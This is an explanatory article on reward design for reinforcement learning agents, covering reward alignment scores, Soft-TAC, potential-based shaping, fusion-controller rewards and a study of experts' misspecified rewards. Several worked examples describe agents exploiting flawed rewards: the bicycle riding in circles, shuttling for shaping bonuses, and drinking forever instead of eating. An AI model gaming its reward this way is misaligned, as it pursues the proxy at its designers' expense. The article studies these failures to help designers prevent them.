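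The designer has found both problems without training an agent. But every w between 7.5 and 20 scores 1, so these five comparisons give no reason to choose 8 over 19. The designer also can't tell from the score whether an agent will learn from the reward, because the score depends only on how the reward ranks recorded drives. For example, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the score, but some learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards.

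The choice of pairs also matters, because recordings that all show similar driving may not reveal how the reward scores other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting clearly different behaviours, for instance from partly trained agents with different rewards. In a small grid world, scores computed from 12 trajectories closely matched those computed from 1,200.

Predicting which reward will train the better agent seems to take more data. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues used a simpler version of the score to discard rewards before training. It predicted which trained agents their automated judge would prefer, but did well better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Their main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, ten per round, so the filter probably had little effect.

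### Does the score help people tune weights?

In an early test, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between two ready-made rewards. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Choosing a reward is easier than designing one, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights themselves.

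Participants tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. The weights covered changes in the craft's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, as well as the use of its side and main engines, crashing, and landing safely. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, updated after every change, and six also saw the score. Nobody trained an agent while tuning. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested them in 125 landings.

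Landing success averaged 0.63 with the score (standard error 0.18) and 0.20 without it (standard error 0.20). Participants who had the score made about 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 for the others, and rated their workload about 30% lower (2.8 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

The averages describe such small groups poorly. Four of the five people without the score designed rewards whose agents never landed on the pad, and the fifth person's agents landed 99% of the time. Among the six with the score, three people's agents landed at least 99% of the time, and the others' landed 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. So four people did very well, three of them with the score. A random split of the 11 participants would put at least three of those four in the group of six about 35% of the time. The paper's p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences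 in the score's favour. A two-sided test would roughly double it.

The result is still encouraging, because the people without the score could have learned much the same thing by counting the pairs their weights got right. The lower workload is also plausible, since the people with the score didn't have to do that counting. But the study gives only a rough idea of how much the score improves the rewards.

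Low scores identified three participants' rewards that encouraged the wrong behavior, but higher scores were a poor guide to whether an agent would land. Two of the three participants gave a positive weight to changes in distance from the pad, which rewards flying away from it, and the third rewarded crashing. Their rewards scored between 0.24 and 0.42, and their agents never landed. The other eight rewards all scored above 0.6, but one that scored 0.68 produced no landings, while one that scored 0.62 produced a landing every time. Lunar Lander's default reward also scores only 0.62, and its agents always land.

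Those first two rewards were very similar. Both had −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for crashing and 10 for landing safely. The one that failed also subtracted 0.1 each time the agent used an engine, and penalised tilting more heavily. The engine penalty may have been the problem, because it applies at every step an engine is used and an agent can avoid it by not slowing down. Another participant, who had the score, set every weight to zero except a bonus of 1,000 for landing safely. This reward described the goal fairly well, scoring 0.73, but it gave its agents little help in reaching that goal, and they landed only 17% of the time.

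### Letting the comparisons set the weights

Even with the score, people made dozens of adjustments by hand. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which lets a computer find the weights. An optimiser can't easily maximise the original score, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the order of any pair, so the optimiser gets no hint about which way to go. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth quantity, the average over all pairs of:

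y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the expert prefers the first trajectory and −1 if the expert prefers the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and α sets its steepness. The average rises as the reward gets closer to reproducing the expert's ranking, even before any pair changes order. With a very large α, the average becomes the original score, except for ties.

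The curve is flat at both ends, so a pair that the reward ranks badly wrong has almost no effect on the weights. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning a reward from comparisons, such pairs still affect the weights strongly. Ignoring them helps if the expert made a mistake. However, Soft-TAC can't distinguish a mistake from a correct judgement that the current weights get badly wrong, so it may ignore both.

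In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC used all 148 comparisons and reached a landing success of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for cross-entropy. The difference could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had the score, without anyone adjusting weights by hand.

The Gran Turismo result was clearer. Muslimani and colleagues first tried to make the agent faster when driving alone, using 1,429 comparisons that a program had labelled by lap time. They learned only the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed. Cross-entropy lowered this weight from its default of 1.0 to about 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to about 7. Averaged over 552 cars at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the best laps took 276.0 seconds with the default reward, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 270.7 with Soft-TAC. The two learned rewards had almost the same alignment scores, 0.965 and 0.97, even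 though their weights differed 14-fold and their lap times differed by seven seconds.

For racing against other cars, experts ranked video recordings from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC learned weights for the overtaking bonus and the collision penalty, both 0.5 by default. For aggressive driving, it raised the overtaking bonus to about 2.8 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. For timid driving, it removed the overtaking bonus and raised the collision penalty to at least 2.2. The aggressive agents averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with 1 for the timid agents, but didn't finish any higher than agents trained on the default reward.

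Some of that contrast came from how the researchers chose among saved versions of each agent. They picked the most aggressive versions for one test and the most timid for the other, including for agents trained on the default reward. Those default agents averaged 9.3 collisions in the first test and 4.4 in the second, although their reward was identical. The learned weights still made a large difference beyond that. The timid reward had an alignment score of about −0.27, meaning it ranked most pairs differently from the experts, yet it produced the driving style they wanted. The researchers had not allowed either weight to go below zero, which may have prevented a better fit.

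Two rewards that match very closely can still produce agents that drive differently. Ma and colleagues took two rewards that had produced poor Gran Turismo agents and adjusted only the weights, until each reward's values on recorded laps correlated almost perfectly with those of their best reward. They then retrained both agents. One improved, while the other finished higher than before but hit other cars more often than they expected from the best reward. The recordings came from a different agent's training, so they may have missed situations in which the adjusted reward and the best one still differed.

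## Edits that help the agent learn, and when they change its goal

Besides adjusting weights, designers can add components to a reward or change the formula that turns a measurement into a reward. They may do this because the goal was wrong, as when a racing team never said that cutting corners was forbidden, or because the agent could not learn from a correct goal and needs more guidance along the way.

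An edit that corrects the goal should change the optimal policy, because the old one produced unwanted behaviour, while a hint, which only helps the agent learn, should leave the optimal policy unchanged. Scoring an expert under the agent's reward helps a designer decide which kind of edit to make, but many edits that designers intend as hints also change the goal.

Knox shows how easily an edit can change the goal, using an agent that has to cross a grid of cells as fast as possible. A reward of −1 for every move matches this goal exactly, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. If the reward is instead 1 for each move towards the goal cell and 0 for any other move, the return is the number of approaching moves, and the agent can make more of those by stepping away and coming back than by arriving. A reward of 0 for approaching and −1 for any other move removes the reason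 to delay, but it penalises wrong moves instead of time, so it fails if someone moves the goal cell or if the designer was mistaken about which moves lead there.

### A bonus for getting closer

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the example of a bicycle on a short path. In a slightly adapted version, the path has four positions, A, B, C and D, with the goal just beyond D. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move from D into the goal gives 100. Riding straight from A to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97, and any detour lowers that total.

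Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the path, so that each such move earns 2 instead of −1. The straight ride then earns 106. But moving forwards and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the bicycle to where it started. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so without discounting the agent does best to shuttle back and forth for ever. Discounting prevents this only if it is strong enough. With γ at 0.99, the agent still does best to go to the goal, but with γ above about 0.995, it does best to ride up to D and shuttle between C and D.

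The slides use a bicycle because a similar problem occurred in a bicycle experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer and riding the other half without being penalised. If the reward had been proportional to the distance gained, ten laps of the largest circle would have earned as much as riding all the way to the target.

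### Potential-based shaping

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus:

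F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Potential works much like height on a hillside. Going up earns a bonus and coming down costs one, so a round trip gains nothing.

The proof is a matter of cancellation. Take an episode of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the usual discounting, the bonuses add up to:

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + γ²(γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂))

The first bracket contributes γφ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²φ(s₂) between the second and third brackets. All that remains is γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀). For an episode of n moves, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives:

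shaped return = original return + γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't affect φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state it starts in. If φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the other extra term, γⁿφ(sₙ), is zero. The return of every trajectory from the same starting state then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the others keep their order. Keeping the order matters in practice because training rarely reaches the optimum. In a task that never ends, γⁿφ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, provided the potentials are bounded.

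Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, φ(s), so the best action in each state stays the same. Klassen proves the theorem this way.

On the bicycle path, let the potentials of A, B, C and D be 0, 3, 6 and 9, let the goal's be 0, and leave out discounting:

| | Original reward | Bonus for moving forwards | Potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
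| One move forwards | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Final move into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Forwards and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |

A move forwards earns 2, as it did with the simple bonus, so the agent has the same incentive to advance. But a move back now subtracts 4, so shuttling loses 2 per round trip, as it did originally.

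### The conditions, and the end of the episode

The guarantee requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the training. In this basic form, the potential depends only on the state. If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state. Within those limits, the designer can choose any potential, even a poor one, without changing the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about how the task works.

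The requirement that end states have zero potential is easy to miss. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the final move is worth 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the good one, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is more than about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at both endings solves this, because the agent then loses the shaping bonuses it collected on the way. Dropping the bonus on the final move, which Grześ had proposed earlier, doesn't solve it, because the potentials of the states just before the two endings could differ just as much.

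Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this applies to any state where an episode stops, including one where a time limit cuts it off. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of time at D on the bicycle path would keep 9 points for getting there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

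A designer can also change the potential during training to adapt the hints to the agent's progress. This doesn't change the agent's goal as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the amount it received on arriving there, because the two still cancel.

Experts can use their knowledge of the task to choose the potential. The ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from there. With that potential, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for every other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Nobody has these values for a hard task, but experts can estimate them. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per move. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time, so a reasonable estimate of the best return is minus the distance to the goal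 divided by 0.8. In another experiment, the agent has to collect flags in order, and the estimate depends on how many it already has.

### Why designers often use other edits

Potential-based shaping can't fix a reward that specifies the wrong goal, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If crashing at speed is optimal under the original reward, it will still be optimal after shaping.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of what each action is worth and improve it with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting estimates. How much this helps depends on where the estimates would otherwise have started. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. Even with the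 ideal potential, the agent still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps when all the estimates started at 1 or at −1. It learned quickly when they started at zero or within 0.01 of it.

The agent's starting estimates affect how it explores because the best action has a shaped reward of exactly zero. If every estimate starts at 1, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If every estimate starts at −1, a mediocre action may look better than the untried ones, and the agent tends to stick with it. Designers can rarely set the starting estimates precisely when a neural network produces them.

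Discounting causes another problem when the agent acts many times a second. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 100, the potential has to rise by more than 1.01 in a single step before the bonus becomes positive. A smaller rise earns a penalty, even though the agent moved in the right direction. The penalties cancel over the whole episode, but at the start of training they can discourage the moves the designer wanted to encourage. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to all the potentials can help, but the constant can't apply where an episode ends, so it may reward or punish ending the episode for no good reason.

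In practice, few designers seem to use safe shaping methods, so few meet these problems. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none used a recognised safe method or separated the shaping from the true reward. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping, and one mentioned that it could do harm. Knox also warns that people who use potential-based shaping tend to overlook its assumptions, including that the agent stores its estimates in a table rather than a neural network.

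Knox recommends writing the true reward first, adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return climbs while the true return falls, the agent is pursuing the shaping reward at the expense of the true one. The lecture also lists a simpler safe method, gradually fading out the shaping during training.

### Tightening the reward for a fusion controller

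Some edits change only how quickly the reward falls as the agent's error grows, without adding a bonus or a new objective. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tested such edits in a collaboration between DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The agent controlled the centre's tokamak, TCV, by reading 92 sensor values and setting the voltages for 19 circuits of magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second.

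The expert benchmark in this field is conventional feedback control. Engineers work out the coil currents in advance, then add feedback loops that correct errors in the plasma's current, position and shape. Software estimates the shape from magnetic readings because the sensors don't measure it directly. These controllers are reliable, but designing one for a new plasma shape can take a long time. In 2022, DeepMind showed that a single trained agent could control the plasma on TCV by itself, though less accurately than conventional control. Tracey and colleagues wanted to narrow that gap, and they measured their progress against earlier agents rather than a conventional controller.

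Each component of their reward starts from an error, such as the distance between the plasma's actual boundary and the desired one. Two thresholds, "good" and "bad", turn this distance d into a reward between 0 and 1:

r = 2 / (1 + 19ˣ), where x = (d − good) / (bad − good)

The reward is exactly 1 at the good threshold and stays there for anything better. At the bad threshold it is 0.1, and beyond that it soon becomes negligible. The default thresholds were 0.5 cm and 5 cm, and the tighter version used 0 and 2.5 cm. Putting some errors into the formula shows what the change does:

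| Error | Reward with default thresholds | Reward with tight thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 cm | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| 5 cm | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

An agent that is off by 0.6 cm has almost nothing left to gain under the default reward, but still has a lot to gain under the tight one. Farther from the target, going from 10 cm to 5 cm raises the default reward by about 0.1 and the tight reward by less than 0.01, so the tight reward gives an agent early in training hardly any indication that it is improving.

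Tracey and colleagues argue that in theory such changes should barely affect the optimal policy, because a smaller error never earns a lower reward. That is roughly true of the bad threshold. But moving the good threshold from 0.5 cm to 0 changes the goal, because the default reward treats every error below 0.5 cm as perfect. The experiments moved both thresholds together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to any improvement.

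### Combining several errors

The agent also has to get the current right, among other things, and the team combined the component rewards with a formula called SmoothMax:

(w₁x₁e^(αx₁) + w₂x₂e^(αx₂) + …) / (w₁e^(αx₁) + w₂e^(αx₂) + …)

Each x is a component's reward, each w is its weight, and α sets how much the worst component dominates. When α is 0, the result is an ordinary weighted average. When α is strongly negative, the result is close to the lowest component reward. Suppose two equally weighted components have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, but with α at −5 the combined reward is 0.33, so the agent can't make up for a badly shaped plasma by controlling the current perfectly. Raising the worse component from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the combined reward to 0.44.

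The formula can slightly penalize improvement in the better component. Raising that component from 0.9 to 1 lowers the total from 0.328 to 0.321, because a component that does very well loses nearly all its weight in the average. Tracey and colleagues note that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve anything except the worst component, which can hurt exploration.

### When a stricter reward helped

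In the simple task, the agent took over a plasma that already had the right shape and had to hold that shape for one second. Over five training runs in simulation, the default reward gave an average boundary error of 0.567 cm. The tight reward cut this by 65%, to 0.201 cm, and also reduced the error in the plasma current. The tight reward gives little guidance far from the target, but that didn't matter here because the agent started at the target.

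The harder task was to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points, and then bring the two together. An X-point is a place where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out and the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Here the team tightened only the component for X-point position, and tried it in two ways:

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) | Current error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
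| Default reward | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Tight reward from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
| Default, then tight reward | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Default, then more training on the default | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.)

Agents trained on the tight reward from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point into place. When the X-point was far from its target, its reward component was close to zero and dominated the total, so progress on the boundary barely changed the total. The wide intervals suggest that some runs succeeded.

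The same tight reward worked well as a second stage of training, when the agent could already form the snowflake. X-point error fell by 57% from the default agent's level. About a third of that improvement came from training for longer, as measured by a control that continued with the default reward. The error with the tight reward was still 47% lower than the control's, and their intervals don't overlap.

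That accuracy may have come with larger errors elsewhere. The agent from the tight second stage had a boundary error 17% higher than the control's and a current error 43% higher. Neither difference is statistically significant with five runs each, but both are in the expected direction, since the edit gave the agent more to gain from placing X-points precisely. A plasma physicist would have to decide whether more accurate X-points are worth the larger boundary and current errors.

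The snowflake results also make it more plausible that training first with the milder off-road penalty would have prevented the collapse at Electronic Arts.

### Changing the reward gradually

Gradually tightening the reward did not clearly improve on the default when Tracey and colleagues tried it on the simple task. The approach would make sense if a loose reward is better early in training and a strict one later. They kept the good threshold at 0 and lowered the bad one from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over the first 60% of training. The boundary error was 0.490 cm, compared with 0.567 cm for the default, and was far worse than the 0.201 cm from using the tight reward throughout.

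The team thinks the changing reward disrupted the part of the system that predicts future reward. The same plasma state earned less reward later in training than it had earlier, and the team did not recalculate the rewards stored with old experience, so the agent was learning from a mixture of old and new rewards. The agent also tends to try fewer new actions as training goes on, which may have left it less able to adapt by the time the reward became strict. The team didn't test these explanations separately.

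The team tried the gradual schedule only on the simple task and the two-stage method only on the snowflake, so the results don't show that one abrupt change is better than many small ones. The simple task also had little need for a loose reward.

Some of the team's other improvements didn't change the reward. In a different task, the agent got stuck for days at about 80% of the maximum reward because it had to make a difficult change of shape partway through each episode. The team split the episode into three parts and started some copies of the simulator at each part, so the agent could practise the difficult change from the start of training. It then took about 10 hours to reach 96% of the maximum, compared with 40 hours before. An edit like this can't change the goal, so it is worth considering before adding a hint to the reward.

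### From the simulator to the machine

All of those errors come from simulation. On the real tokamak, the ranking of the agents for the simple task changed:

| Agent | Boundary error in simulation (cm) | Boundary error on TCV (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier agent | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, default reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, tight reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The tight reward halved the error in simulation but did worse than the default on the machine. Each agent had only one run on the machine, so the difference might be chance. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range the agent had trained on, and that the more finely tuned agent coped less well with this. Either way, improving the reward further would have helped little on this task, because the main limitation was now the simulator. A designer looking only at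 the simulated errors could not have known this.

For the snowflake, the tight reward did help on the machine. The X-point error was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm for an earlier agent, a reduction of about 52% (the paper's text says 59.7%). The error in simulation was only 0.27 cm. The agent brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm, but the plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and the agent lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over. The error figures cover only the time before that. The earlier agent also lacked the other improvements to training, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

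### What later fusion controllers do

Researchers at the company Next Step Fusion and their partners (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025) have since used the same kind of reward on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, without changing it during training. They set the good threshold to 0 and the bad one to 8 cm, and combined the rewards for boundary, centre and X-point using SmoothMax with α at −5. The agent always gains by being more accurate because the good threshold is 0, and the 8 cm threshold still gives it a usable signal early in training. To help the agent cope with such a strict reward, they also started each episode near the target shape and ended it if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm.

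Potential-based shaping would suit this controller poorly. The controller acts every millisecond during training, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a positive potential would have to grow by more than 11% in one millisecond for the agent to earn a bonus.

On the machine, one of these agents kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most runs. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but by 4 cm vertically, even though SmoothMax gives most of the weight to whichever objective is doing worst. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated plasma and the real one, which no change to the reward would remove.

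In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) kept the 8 cm threshold and the α of −5 for an agent that has to follow changing target shapes, even when some sensors have failed. They also ran the agent and the benchmark, DIII-D's conventional controller, on the same three targets in a simulator. The conventional controller was more accurate each time, with boundary errors of 1.87, 2.73 and 2.65 cm against the agent's 4.50, 3.42 and 3.73 cm. It had the advantage of being tuned for those conditions, but unlike the agent, it can't cope with missing sensors.

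They also report the reward each controller earned, which amounts to scoring an expert under the agent's own reward. The conventional controller averaged 0.71, 0.58 and 0.54 per step, and the agent averaged 0.37, 0.47 and 0.44. The reward already ranks the better controller higher, so the agent falls short because of its training, its inputs or the simulator it learned in. One of the team's experiments fits this explanation. They also trained the agent's network to predict how far the plasma was from its target shape, and the boundary error fell from 4.8 to 4.0 cm while the average reward hardly changed.

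*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller that doesn't use thresholds. The agent regulates the plasma's stored heat and a property of its magnetic field called the edge safety factor. Its reward combines the errors in those two quantities and gives −1 for a failed step.

### Rewards that follow the learner

The two-stage reward for the snowflake relied on people to judge when the agent was ready for something stricter. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis, turns that judgement into a calculation. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Devidze wrote with Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Adish Singla, sets out the procedure. It starts with the original reward and a target policy that an expert wants the agent to learn. In each round:

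1. The expert looks at the agent's current policy.
2. From a set of permitted rewards, the expert picks the one that should do most to move that policy towards the target.
3. The agent trains on this reward, which gives it a new policy for the next round.

Limiting which rewards the expert may use protects the agent's goal. Devidze wants a designed reward to be invariant, meaning that any policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the original reward. It should also be simple enough for people to read, for instance by being non-zero in only a few states or by following a small decision tree. The expert then looks for the most informative reward that meets these requirements.

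In one of the test tasks, an agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key before going to the goal. If the agent keeps walking past the key, the most useful reward might be one for picking it up. Once the agent does that reliably, this reward no longer helps it learn, and the next round could encourage it to carry the key to the goal. A fixed reward has to encourage both steps from the start. It also has to work for every agent, whereas Devidze's method produces different rewards for agents that begin with different habits. The thesis tests the method on groups of such agents as well as on single ones.

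The rewards change during training, as they did in the gradual schedule for the tokamak, so the agent's predictions of future reward could become outdated in the same way. The invariance requirement keeps the goal from changing, but it doesn't keep these predictions up to date.

A bigger obstacle is that Devidze's framework requires the expert to have the optimal policy and to know how much return it earns from each state. That is feasible for the thesis's test tasks, a small grid of rooms and the line with the key. A racing driver or a plasma physicist can demonstrate good control but can't write down its value in every state. An expert who could do so would already have the ideal potential for shaping. The advantage of Devidze's rewards would then be that people can read and check them, whereas shaping with the ideal potential spreads small rewards and penalties over nearly every state.

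## How experts' revisions misstate the task

Devidze's expert already knows the optimal policy, but reward designers usually have only a rough idea of it, so a hint they add can easily change the agent's goal. Booth and colleagues measured how often this happens when people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, a version of one that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto published in 2009. The researchers could compute the optimal policy for any reward in this world, so they could check a reward without training an agent on it.

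### Food in one corner, water in another

The agent moves around a square grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating keeps hunger away for a single step. It can drink only at the water. An agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

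The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best strategy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and go back to the water. There are 12 ways to place the food and water. On a 4-by-4 grid the walk between them takes three steps in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest.

The designer chooses only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Here is the task metric written as a reward, next to the rewards that two participants submitted:

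| State | Task metric | Participant P25 | Participant P23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The metric is a sparse reward, because the agent gets no reward until it eats. But the grid is so small that an agent moving at random finds the food often enough for every learning algorithm in the study to learn from this reward.

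### An hour to design a reward

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were doctoral students, 5 were master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. To qualify, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. They were experts in reinforcement learning, not in the task's domain, but they hardly needed any domain expertise because the rules of the task fit in a paragraph. The study therefore tests the reward designer's half of the job, which is to turn a goal that everyone understands into numbers.

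Each person worked for an hour in a programming notebook, choosing a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and thinking aloud while a researcher took notes. They had to train at least three agents, and the notebook plotted each agent's score on the task metric beside its return under the participant's own reward. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 people struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

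The researchers then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and counted how long it kept the agent from being hungry. They considered a reward valid for a layout if its policy did as well as the one computed from the task metric. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. In the hardest, only 14 were, so 16 people (53%) had submitted a misspecified reward. People did somewhat better on the smaller grid, where 10 of 18 rewards were valid in the hardest layout, compared with 4 of 12 on the larger grid.

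This calculation used each participant's own discount factor, so some of the failures may come from discounting the future too heavily. Some people may also never have seen their reward fail. The notebook put the food and water in new random corners for each agent, with a one-in-three chance that the corners were opposite. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing that layout.

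All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their reward, although submitting the metric itself with the standard discount factor would have passed every test by definition.

### Rating each state and forgetting the sum

In the study, 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was. P25 gave 1 to the best state, neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, both hungry and thirsty. P25 thought thirst was worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. These are sensible ratings of single moments, since an agent that has just drunk can go and eat, while a thirsty one must first walk to water.

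But the agent collects its reward at every step. If it keeps drinking at the water, it stays hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over an episode. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The probability that the agent gets there without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Otherwise it has to turn back, losing 1 at every step until it reaches the water.

Even a successful trip pays badly under P25's reward:

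- Nine steps to the food earn 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- Eating lasts ten steps on average, and thirst arrives on the last of them, so it earns 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65.
- Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, cost 9.
- One drink earns 0.3.

That comes to 2.65 for 29 steps, in which standing at the water would have earned 8.7. Averaging over successful and failed trips, without discounting, gives these approximate totals for 200 steps:

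| Behaviour | Steps without hunger | Return, P25's reward | Return, P23's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staying at the water | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Fetching food nine steps away | 45 | −17 | 77 |
| Fetching food three steps away | 106 | 64 | 124 |

When the walk is long, both rewards make it optimal to drink forever and never eat. When it is short, P23's reward works and P25's is close to a tie.

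Lowering the 0.3 in P25's reward to zero isn't enough to fix it. Staying at the water would then earn nothing, while fetching food nine steps away would still lose about 40 per episode. If the other three numbers stay the same, the 0.3 has to drop below about −0.32 before fetching food scores better than staying at the water. Much of the problem comes from the −1 that the agent receives at every step of the walk back. Another participant, P5, noticed this while revising a reward and concluded that the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large.

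About 30% of participants made comments that showed they were thinking about how rewards add up. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. P23 evidently understood the problem but didn't know how large a reward was safe, which depends on the length of the walk and the chance of thirst.

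*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains this kind of failure theoretically, showing that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can lead to severely wrong behaviour. It identifies two properties that make a task vulnerable. The first is that the agent can't visit the highly rewarded states often. The second is that some states lead to high rewards later and are easy to visit often, but earn well below average themselves. The food is an example of the first, because thirst keeps the agent from staying there, and the water is an example of the second.

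In Hungry Thirsty, even a small error in the reward can change what the agent should do. If the reward is the task metric plus a bonus for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent should fetch food only while the bonus stays below a limit, which falls as the food gets farther away. The limit is about 0.71 when the food is three steps away, about 0.36 at nine steps, and about 0.17 at 16 steps, the longest walk on the larger grid.

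P25's ratings would have done no harm if they had been added to the task metric as potentials, because potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a better state, not for staying there. The reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found best for their version of the task also encourages drinking, but only slightly. It gives −0.01 when the agent is hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 when it is both, compared with at least 0.5 for eating.

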